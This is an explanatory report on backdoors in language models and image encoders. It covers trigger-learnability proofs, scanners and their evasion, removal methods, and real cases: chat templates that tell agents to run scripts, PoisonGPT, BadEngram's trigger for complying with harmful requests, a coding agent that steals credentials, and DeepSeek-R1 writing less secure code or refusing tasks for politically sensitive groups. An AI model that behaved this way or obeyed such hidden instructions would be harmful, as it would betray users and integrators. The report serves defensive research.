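Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models come from training on doctored examples. Kaneko asked whether such a backdoor could be asymmetric like a digital signature, so that the attacker can easily produce triggers but nobody else can learn the rule behind them. It cannot if information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples.

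The proof is short:

1. The supplier's training procedure takes examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger" and produces a model that misbehaves on triggers, including new ones.
2. To predict whether a new input is a trigger, run that model and see whether it misbehaves.
3. The training procedure and this check together are a method for learning the trigger rule. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and goes off on 2% of other inputs, the predictions have the same error rates.
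4. A defender with as many labelled examples, drawn from the same source, can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

If a rule is too hard to learn efficiently, the supplier can't plant it by poisoning the training data. This holds even if the supplier has a secret key, because a defender with full access can read the key if it is in the input or the system prompt, and otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

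Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and one of two rules decided which lists were triggers. Under the first, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the second, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret factor, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to misbehave on triggers, and the defender trained another copy of the same model to answer whether a list was a trigger. The attacker and defender had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers for the results below. Accuracy is the average of the scores on triggers and non-triggers, so guessing gives 50%.

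| Model | One secret position: attacker | One secret position: defender | 16 secret weights: attacker | 16 secret weights: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The defender learned the easy rule almost as well as the attacker planted it, and both failed completely on the hard one. The attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on their own hard-rule training examples, so they had memorised the triggers without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, so it is not cryptographically secure, but it is very difficult to learn with the gradient-based training that both sides used.

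The pattern was similar for three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers averaged 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and the defenders 84%, 80% and 88%. Designing these attacks to evade particular detectors did not make their rules harder to learn from examples.

### The examples an integrator does not have

The proof assumes that the defender starts with labelled triggers, but an integrator usually has none. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get them by deliberately trying to break the model or by investigating an attack after it happens. An integrator who approves a checkpoint before deployment can't rely on the second source.

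An integrator that knows what the planted behaviour looks like can label any input by running it through the model and checking whether the backdoor activates. Inputs that contain the trigger are harder to get. They are easy to find in the number-list experiment because half of all possible lists are triggers, but a real attacker would choose a rare trigger.

Another of Kaneko's experiments is closer to an integrator's position. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples. Some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000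 examples. The defender also knew the exact response the attacker had planted, which an integrator normally would not.

Kaneko limits the claim to reconstruction. The proof does not establish that a defender can detect a poisoned model, elicit its backdoor or remove it.

### Which result applies to which supplier

The table covers suppliers who plant backdoors in different ways. "Infeasible" means infeasible for an efficient tester under the cryptographic assumptions of each proof.

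| What the supplier does | Detecting | Eliciting | Reconstructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a signature check to a model | Infeasible by queries, but may be possible from the weights | Infeasible, even with the weights | May be possible if the tester finds the check in the weights |
| Tampers with the random numbers in a random Fourier features network | Infeasible, even with the weights | No easier than in an honest network | Infeasible, even with the weights |
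| Compiles a cryptographic check into a transformer | Not ruled out with the weights | Infeasible, even with the weights | Not ruled out |
| Poisons the labels of training data | Not settled by the proof | Not settled by the proof | No harder than planting, given enough labelled triggers |

A hostile supplier controls the file it publishes, so it isn't limited to the last row, but an attacker who can only slip examples into an honest developer's training data is. A republisher can use either approach, and some attacks combine them. Kaneko notes, for example, that part of the weight-poisoning attack by Kurita and colleagues edits the weights directly.

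Kaneko's argument should also apply to a poisoned model that an integrator has fine-tuned on clean data, because that data contains no information about the trigger rule. A defender with enough labelled triggers could repeat the supplier's training and then the integrator's fine-tuning, and would learn whatever part of the rule had survived. The experiments did not test this.

Much less is known about what happens after fine-tuning when the supplier writes the weights. No one has proved that a backdoor in a large pretrained model can be undetectable from the weights and also survive an integrator's training with a new output layer. Nor has anyone proved that an integrator who has the weights but not the triggers can always detect a backdoor that a supplier planted by ordinary poisoning.

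## Can examining the model itself find or remove a backdoor?

Examining the model can sometimes find or remove a backdoor. An integrator that has the weights can search for a small input change that makes the model misbehave. Scanners that work this way have caught nearly all the backdoors they were built to find, but have missed nearly all backdoors of some other kinds. Removal is harder to verify, because several repairs seemed to work but failed when researchers trained the model further.

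### Trigger inversion

A small patch is enough to make a classifier with a sticker backdoor label any sign as the target class, while a patch that did this to every picture in a clean classifier would normally have to cover much more of the image. *Trigger inversion* uses this difference by searching for the smallest change that has this effect.

The best-known version comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), whose authors include all four designers of the latent backdoor. It needs white-box access and some correctly labelled images, and it has three steps:

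1. Choose a label and search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to nearly every image.
2. Repeat the search for every other label.
3. Compare the patches. If one is far smaller than the rest, its label is probably the attacker's target.

In the first step, a patch consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask *m*. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image. A pixel with the colour *x* becomes (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ. For a label *t*, the search minimises

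ℓ(*t*, *F*(patched image)) + λ · |*m*|

where *F* is the classifier, ℓ is the penalty for any answer other than *t*, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask values, which measures the patch's size. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch still worked on more than 99% of images.

In the third step, Neural Cleanse uses an anomaly index to decide whether a patch is "far smaller" than the others. Suppose a classifier has seven labels, with patch sizes of 130, 110, 100, 90, 80, 60 and 16. The median is 90. The distances from the median are 40, 20, 10, 0, 10, 30 and 74, and the median of those distances is 20. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, a standard statistical correction, to get about 30. The patch of size 16 is 74 below the median, so its anomaly index is 74/30, or about 2.5. The method flags any unusually small patch with an index above 2, so it flags this one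 but not the patch of size 60, whose index is about 1.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean model had one below 2. The scan was less precise about which label the attacker had chosen. In a network trained to recognize 1,283 people's faces, it flagged the right person and 23 others. That scan took 5.2 hours, but the researchers cut the time to 1.3 hours by stopping most of the searches early.

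The recovered patch may not look like the attacker's trigger. In the traffic-sign network, the two were in the same place and close in size, at 14.7 for the recovered patch and 16 for the attacker's. In another network, used for face recognition, the attacker's trigger had a size of 3,481, but the search found a patch of size 311 elsewhere in the image that worked just as well. A tester can use such a patch to show that the model is compromised, but not to tell security staff what to look for on camera.

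The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images from any class, and that most labels have no backdoor.

### Why the method fails on an encoder

An encoder has no labels for the second step to go through. The integrator could add a classification head and scan the finished classifier, but the result then depends on which classes it has. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, planted a backdoor in an encoder using a picture of the digit 1 as the target. They then built three classifiers on it and scanned each with Neural Cleanse:

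| Classifier's task | Contains the target class? | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 |
| Everyday objects | No | 1.23 |

Only the first classifier exceeded the threshold of 2. An integrator that only needs to recognise traffic signs might not mind, because the attacker could not make its system output "1". The misses matter more to someone who approves an encoder for a whole company, because another team may later use it to read numbers.

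### DECREE: searching in feature space

Feng and colleagues designed a scanner called DECREE that needs no labels. An encoder with a BadEncoder-style backdoor gives every triggered image nearly the same feature vector, whatever else is in the picture. They measured this on 1,024 random images, using cosine similarity:

| Encoder | Average similarity without trigger | Average similarity with trigger |
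|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

To test an encoder for a backdoor, DECREE searches for the smallest patch that makes unrelated images produce nearly identical vectors, with an average similarity above 0.99. It flags the encoder if the patch is less than a tenth of the largest possible size. The tester needs some unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the encoder's pretraining data. One search covers the whole encoder, and in a speed test the search took 15 to 20 seconds.

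In a test of 444 encoders, DECREE caught 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders in which the attacker's target was a text caption instead of a picture. The test set somewhat favoured DECREE, because encoders attacked with picture targets were included only if their backdoors worked at least 99% of the time.

Even with a false alarm rate of 1.8%, most alarms can be false when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 encoders on a public platform had a backdoor, a scan with these error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 180 clean encoders. An alarm would therefore justify investigating an encoder but wouldn't prove tampering.

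An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to evade it by spreading out the feature vectors of triggered images. Feng and colleagues built such an encoder, and it escaped detection, but its attack success rate on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They also report that DECREE may miss triggers that cover the whole image. DECREE searches for the smallest patch, but a faint change to every pixel covers a large area.

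### CLIP-Inspector: searching for faint triggers

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the patch's area with a limit on its strength. The search may change every pixel, but it can move each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each class, it looks for one faint pattern that, across 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task, raises that class's score as far as possible above the highest score among the other classes. A class is suspicious if the search succeeds easily and the resulting pattern works on new images.

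The researchers considered a supplier that adapts CLIP for a customer by training a small extra network to adjust the text descriptions of the classes, and hides the backdoor in that network. The image encoder stays clean, so scanning the encoder alone would find nothing.

CLIP-Inspector was tested on 50 adapted models, 40 of which had one of four kinds of backdoor. It caught 38 of the 40 and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. All three mistakes were on tasks whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft.

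The paper also compares scanners by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. CLIP-Inspector scored 0.973 and Neural Cleanse 0.495, where guessing gives 0.5.

Jindal and colleagues then tested the scanner against an attacker who trains the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that an approximate reconstruction will fail. The reconstructed patterns worked less often, but the scanner still detected the backdoors reliably, and the attack's own success rate fell from 98% to 64%.

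The scanner also found backdoors planted in CLIP's image encoder itself, though the researchers tried only three trigger patterns there. The scanner still needs a list of classes, and in the main tests the list of 50 always included the attacker's target. Nobody has tested it on triggers defined by meaning, such as the presence of a red car in a picture.

### BAIT: searching for the planted response

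Trigger inversion is much harder in a language model than in an image classifier. A traffic-sign classifier may have 43 possible targets, whereas an attacker can make a language model write anything. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token responses, and the tester doesn't know the trigger either. Text is also discrete, so a search can't change a word slightly and see whether that helps, as it can with a pixel.

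*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect a backdoor without searching for its trigger. A model that learns to answer every triggered prompt with the same sentence also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the words before it. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, this link between the words stays strong even when the prompt contains no trigger.

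The scanner takes about 20 unrelated, ordinary prompts, starts the model's answer to each with the same token, and examines how the model would continue. A clean model's continuations depend on the prompt, so nearly identical continuations across all the prompts probably mean the scanner has found the planted response. Trying every token in the vocabulary means testing 640,000 combinations of prompt and first token, which is feasible. The tester needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights.

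Across 153 language models and six kinds of attack, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the task. It also came first in round 19 of TrojAI, a series of backdoor-scanning competitions funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Its ROC-AUC there was 1.00, meaning it scored every backdoored model higher than every clean one. An integrator with a single model would still have to choose a threshold without knowing whether the model is backdoored, so these figures don't translate directly into detection and false alarm rates.

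Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors with one fixed response, so the method should suit a backdoor that makes an agent always run the same planted command. It is less likely to find one that makes a model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests, because those responses vary with the request.

### Microsoft's scanner: making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored language models often memorise the poisoned training examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it generate text. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings for how the model chooses each token. Many of the resulting texts closely resemble the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

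The scanner next groups similar texts and extracts strings that keep recurring. This leaves far fewer candidates than the billions of strings that a tester would otherwise have to try. It then places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three things:

- *Attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws unusually little on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.
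- *Entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's possible answers are. A trigger with a fixed response makes them much less varied.
- *Divergence*, the difference between the model's answers with and without the candidate.

The scanner outputs a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs no training and no knowledge of the planted behaviour, and it can succeed with only part of the trigger because many backdoors respond to fragments.

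Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The announcement describes the false alarm rate as low but gives no figure, and it says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

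The scanner also relies on the supplier having planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If the supplier instead wrote a trigger check directly into the weights, the model would have no such examples to repeat.

Triggers defined by subject are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 texts in its fictional-franchise experiment and found only one related to the franchise, which it argues shows how little this kind of sampling can reveal. The experiment used a single setting and texts of only 30 tokens, so it does not fully test Microsoft's scanner. The paper's own method, which compares a suspect model's internal values with another model's, ranked the relevant text second of the 512. But the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and an arithmetic statement, so a reviewer would still have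 had to recognise which text mattered.

Qin, Hua and colleagues gave the tester a large advantage by assuming that it already knew the planted behaviour and only had to find the trigger. The triggers were semantic conditions, such as the year being 2028. Their methods use the model's internal values to infer which situation would produce the behaviour. The methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

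### Reading internal values as the model runs

An integrator can also monitor a model's internal values while it processes an input. A *linear probe* multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of those probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting texts that contained no information about the trigger.

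A probe like this could stop an attack in a deployed system even if no one has found the trigger. It is less useful before deployment because it has nothing to detect until a triggered input arrives. The same paper warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

Reading a model's internal values can also mislead. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* examined backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal values closely resemble those for a harmless one. A monitor that checks those values for signs of a harmful request could therefore miss it when an attacker uses the backdoor.

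### Removing what a scan finds

If trigger inversion has recovered a working trigger, the integrator can add it to ordinary training images, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune the model on them. Unlike ordinary clean data, these images cause the backdoored model to make mistakes, which fine-tuning can then correct. Jindal and colleagues used this method on their 40 backdoored models and ten with the stricter trigger, cutting the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% with almost no change in accuracy.

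*From Poisoned to Aware* applies a similar idea to language models. It uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to describe its own trigger, then bases its defences on that description.

Other repairs don't need the trigger. *Fine-pruning*, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, targets neurons that hardly respond to clean images, because a backdoor may rely on them. The integrator sets these neurons to zero and then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. The method fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their traffic-sign network, accuracy fell rapidly.

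MIMIC uses distillation, with a clean reference encoder as the teacher and the suspect encoder as the student. The student learns to match the teacher's feature vectors and the areas of an image to which the teacher's layers respond. MIMIC weights each layer according to how much information its values give about the final feature vector. The drawback is that an integrator with a trustworthy encoder of the same kind could usually build on that one instead.

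For language models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that finding the parts of a network that recognise a trigger isn't enough to disable the backdoor. The researchers studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. They broke the models' internal values into simpler components, some of which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other components, in the values passed from layer to layer, did suppress it. The researchers knew the triggers, but an integrator wouldn't.

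Another approach, targeted latent adversarial training, finds changes to a model's internal activations that produce bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even a provably undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that in certain tasks an integrator can correct a model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The integrator queries the model on random inputs and uses those answers to work out the right answer for a suspicious input, without relying on the model's own answer to that input.

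For example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and an attacker has made the model answer 0 when the input is 7. The integrator picks a random number, say 20, and queries the model on 27 (7 + 20) and on 20. The model answers 81 and 60. The difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7.

In general, if the correct function *f* is linear, then for any random *r*

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

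If inputs run from 0 to 999 and wrap around after 999, *x* + *r* is equally likely to be any of these numbers, whichever *x* the attacker chose. A model that is wrong on 1% of inputs therefore gives a wrong difference at most 2% of the time. The integrator can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result. This would defeat even a backdoor that responds to a digital signature, because a random input almost never contains a valid signature.

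The theorem requires that the correct answers closely follow a suitable mathematical pattern and that the model is accurate on most inputs of the kind the method uses. The proofs cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and functions dominated by a few wave-like components. The pattern depends only on the task, so an attacker can't break it with a cleverer backdoor. But recognising traffic signs doesn't meet this condition. Adding random noise to a photograph of a stop sign produces a picture whose label reveals nothing about the original, and no known formula connects the two. The theorem shows that removal doesn't always require detection, but it gives no method for today's image encoders or language models.

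### Seven defences against *Poison-then-Hide*

*Poison-then-Hide* reports trials of seven defences against a backdoor that stays inactive until the integrator fine-tunes the model. The researchers who designed the attack ran the trials, using their own versions of several defences, so a defence's designers might have got better results. Most trials used the ResNet-50 models for remote-sensing images, with "parking lot" as the target class.

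Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five released models and one of the five fine-tuned ones. That detection was probably luck, because "parking lot" was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. DECREE flagged none of these ten models. Neither scanner flagged any of ten clean models.

Both scanners look for a small patch, but this trigger is a faint change across the whole image. The trigger also had almost no effect yet on the released models' output, so Neural Cleanse had even less to find. But five models is a small sample, and a scanner that caught 45% of such models would still miss all five about one time in twenty.

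Four of the other defences try to repair the model. The table shows how often the trigger worked after each repair, and after the researchers then fine-tuned the repaired model on clean data.

| Repair | Model repaired | Attack success after repair | After further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Released | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Pruning | Fine-tuned | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, clean reference encoder | Released | 0.3% | 19.9% |
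| MIMIC, clean reference encoder | Fine-tuned | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned encoder as reference | Released | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC, pruned encoder as reference | Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| MARTINI | Poisoned | 99.9% | 81.5% |
| CLIP-Inspector | CLIP | 2.2% | Not tested |

For comparison, the rate in the fine-tuned ResNet-50 models was 87.1% without any repair, and chance among the 45 classes is about 2%.

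Pruning the fine-tuned models reduced the attack success rate to 20.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.9% to 61.7%, too low for an integrator to deploy them. A little more training restored accuracy to 92.4% but raised the attack success rate to 47.6%. The attack is designed to make the backdoor share features with the ordinary task, which may be why pruning damaged both and further training restored both.

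MIMIC with a truly clean reference encoder did best among the ResNet-50 repairs. With a pruned copy as the reference, which is closer to what an integrator would have, the backdoor returned much more strongly. Results also varied widely between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the 47.5% average runs from about 22% to 73%.

MARTINI reconstructs triggers and retrains the model on them, much as CLIP-Inspector does, but in this trial it lowered accuracy to 62.0% without weakening the attack. According to the paper, MARTINI was applied to a fine-tuned model, but the starting figures are identical to those for the poisoned model before the attacker concealed the backdoor, so the trial may have used that version.

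The remaining defence, DeDe, filters suspicious inputs instead of changing the model. It cut the apparent attack success rate on ResNet-50 to 17.7%, but mainly by rejecting images, including 79% of the clean ones. The attack still worked on 95.6% of the triggered images that DeDe let through.

CLIP-Inspector was the only clear success. It flagged all five CLIP models and cut the attack's success rate to chance, while accuracy stayed at 95.1%. Its search allows faint changes to the whole image, which is the kind of change the trigger makes. The researchers had to adapt it to fully fine-tuned models, and they tested it only on CLIP. They report no scans of clean CLIP models, so the trial gives no false alarm rate. They also did not train the repaired models further, and MIMIC's results looked just as good before further training.

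### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner has been shown to detect. Suppose an integrator thinks there is a 1% chance that an encoder has a backdoor, and that a small patch and a faint whole-image pattern are equally likely triggers. If a scanner detects 99% of the first kind and none of the second, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.5%. Running the same scanner again would not lower it much further, but running one that searches for faint patterns would.

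The integrator also has to check a repair again after any later training, including training meant to recover lost accuracy. In the *Poison-then-Hide* trials, the researchers could see the backdoor return because they had the real trigger. An integrator that uses pruning or MIMIC has no trigger to test with, and would see only that accuracy had recovered. After a repair based on trigger inversion, it can at least retest the trigger it found and repeat the search in case a different trigger now works.

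## Have inherited backdoors been found outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deployed product inheriting a backdoor deliberately planted in a model's weights. Attackers have put harmful programs and instructions into model files, and researchers have planted backdoors in widely used models to show that this can be done. One popular model writes less secure code when its instructions mention certain political subjects, though probably nobody planted that behaviour on purpose. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how common such backdoors are, because the usual tests cannot find them.

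### Malicious files on Hugging Face

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the security site Malspark, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two publishers, with 2,428 downloads in total. As Düzgün points out, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the word "victims" in the title overstates the finding.

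All five were GGUF files. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a *chat template*, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. A template can add instructions that the user never sees. In one publisher's models, when the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted an instruction to download and run a script, which an agent with access to the command line might follow. The other publisher had attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of two model files, past the point where software stops reading. That publisher later changed the templates so that the models' replies included instructions for users to run a command that would unpack the program.

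From the outside, the first publisher's models behave like backdoored ones, because they answer normally until the trigger appears. But the rule is readable text, so a reviewer can find it by opening the template. Düzgün's tool can build a clean copy of the file without changing the weights. Fine-tuning would not remove the rule if the integrator kept the template. Switching to a file format that stores only weights doesn't solve the problem either, since those models usually come with a template in a separate file. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) had already described this kind of attack in February, in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, and noted that it requires no access to the model's training or to the system that runs it.

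Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this is not the rate of backdoored models. The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would have missed a backdoor in a model's weights.

The count also leaves out malicious repositories from other attackers, who used different methods that autumn. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 repositories, found by the company Pluto Security, that posed as small test versions of the Qwen2 language model. They included Python code that ran if the user allowed it. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that in November the security company JFrog found fake models that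 stole passwords and access keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no real victim.

These attackers had little reason to alter the weights. An attached program can run as soon as the victim loads the model, while a backdoor in the weights helps the attacker only if somebody deploys the model and it then receives an input containing the trigger.

### Demonstrations with real models

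In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the original developer's name, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark was within 0.1% of the original's. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen tests for toxic language and is unlikely to expose a mistake about the moon landing. The edit also had no secret trigger, since anyone who asked the question could get the false answer.

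Just over 40 people downloaded PoisonGPT before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but didn't mention the false fact. Huynh, the chief executive of Mithril Security, told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the edit and were unlikely to use the model in production. His company was also promoting a product for proving how a model was trained. PoisonGPT was a publicity exercise on a public platform with no known victim, yet AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* uses it as its example of an attack that has already happened "in the wild".

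A more recent demonstration used a much larger model. In October 2026, Pillar Security announced BadEngram, which two of its researchers had developed with two from Fujitsu. It exploits a new design in which a language model keeps some of its knowledge in a large table. At each point in a text, the model uses the last few tokens to look up a list of stored numbers, *e*, and adds them to its internal values, *h*. Leaving out some details, the calculation is

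*h*′ = *h* + α · *We*

where *W* is a grid of weights that converts the stored numbers into a form the model can use. The *gate*, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the result to add. A particular phrase always retrieves the same entries from the table. A supplier can therefore train the conversion and the gate so that the entries for a trigger phrase push the model towards the planted behaviour, while other entries have almost their usual effect.

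*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) first tested this explanation on a tiny model with 14.2 million weights, where the backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs. Forcing the gates shut at the trigger, or replacing the retrieved numbers with those from a clean model, cut this rate to 0.32% or less, even though the trigger was still in the text.

They then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights that its developer had released openly in August. They changed only 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the total, and left the table unchanged. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They tested it on two standard collections of such requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They prepared a separate altered model for each collection and phrased the requests to get around the model's safeguards.

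| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered models were no more likely to comply than the original. The model prepared for AdvBench also complied with 45.0% of HarmBench requests that contained the trigger, so it had not just memorised the AdvBench requests. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

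An integrator that compared only the main part of the network with the original would find no change. To detect the alteration, it would have to compare every weight, including those that control the table. These results cover the altered checkpoints, not products fine-tuned from them. Fogel and colleagues set out to show that such a backdoor can exist, and they do not estimate how many there are.

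### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that irrelevant words in the instructions given to DeepSeek-R1 changed the model's behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 is a widely used open language model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the downloaded weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's own app could not have caused the change.

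The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a phrase to the system prompt saying whom the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation based in Taiwan. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, which gave 30,250 answers. Another language model then rated the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

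With no added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

The Tibet figure is unlikely to be due to chance. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate of 19%. If that normal rate is accurate and the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one variation in 1,000, and CrowdStrike tried 121. The affected phrases also concern subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, which is further evidence against chance.

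This would be a very poor backdoor. If insecure code is treated as the planted behaviour, the attack success rate is 27.2% and the false trigger rate is 19%. An attacker who wanted to harm users in Tibet would get one extra flawed answer for every 12 requests and would have no control over the flaw.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training a model to comply could teach it to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association might affect unrelated work such as programming. Researchers call this kind of side effect *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. The report includes no response from DeepSeek.

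DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-sentence refusal. These refusals look more like a deliberate restriction than the security flaws do, and they are much easier to notice.

Whatever the cause, integrators inherited the behaviour. CrowdStrike found largely the same pattern, often with stronger effects, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. This suggests that the behaviour passed through distillation on text alone, which rarely happened with the planted backdoors in laboratory tests. However, in its published report, CrowdStrike gives no figures for the smaller model and doesn't say how the Llama model behaved before distillation.

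The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident because flawed code can harm the people who rely on it. The classification doesn't require that anyone intended the flaws.

### The cost of planting a backdoor

Planting a backdoor in an open model takes little time or computing power. The developer sshh12 (2025) published *BadSeek*, a near-copy of a Qwen coding model that inserts malicious code under certain conditions, and says the training took 30 minutes on a single graphics processor and changed only the model's first layer. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg used an everyday office request as the trigger, which would not look suspicious to a reader.

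In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights and ran it inside a coding agent. The agent worked normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* (slabb, 2026) reports that this cost under $50. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProjectDiscovery's warning about "abliterated" models, which volunteers have edited so that they no longer refuse requests. People download these models for their changed weights, so a difference from the original doesn't alarm them.

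These are the costs of planting a backdoor in one's own copy of a model. The attacker still has to persuade an integrator to use that copy, and the integrator's fine-tuning may remove a backdoor that cost $50 to plant.

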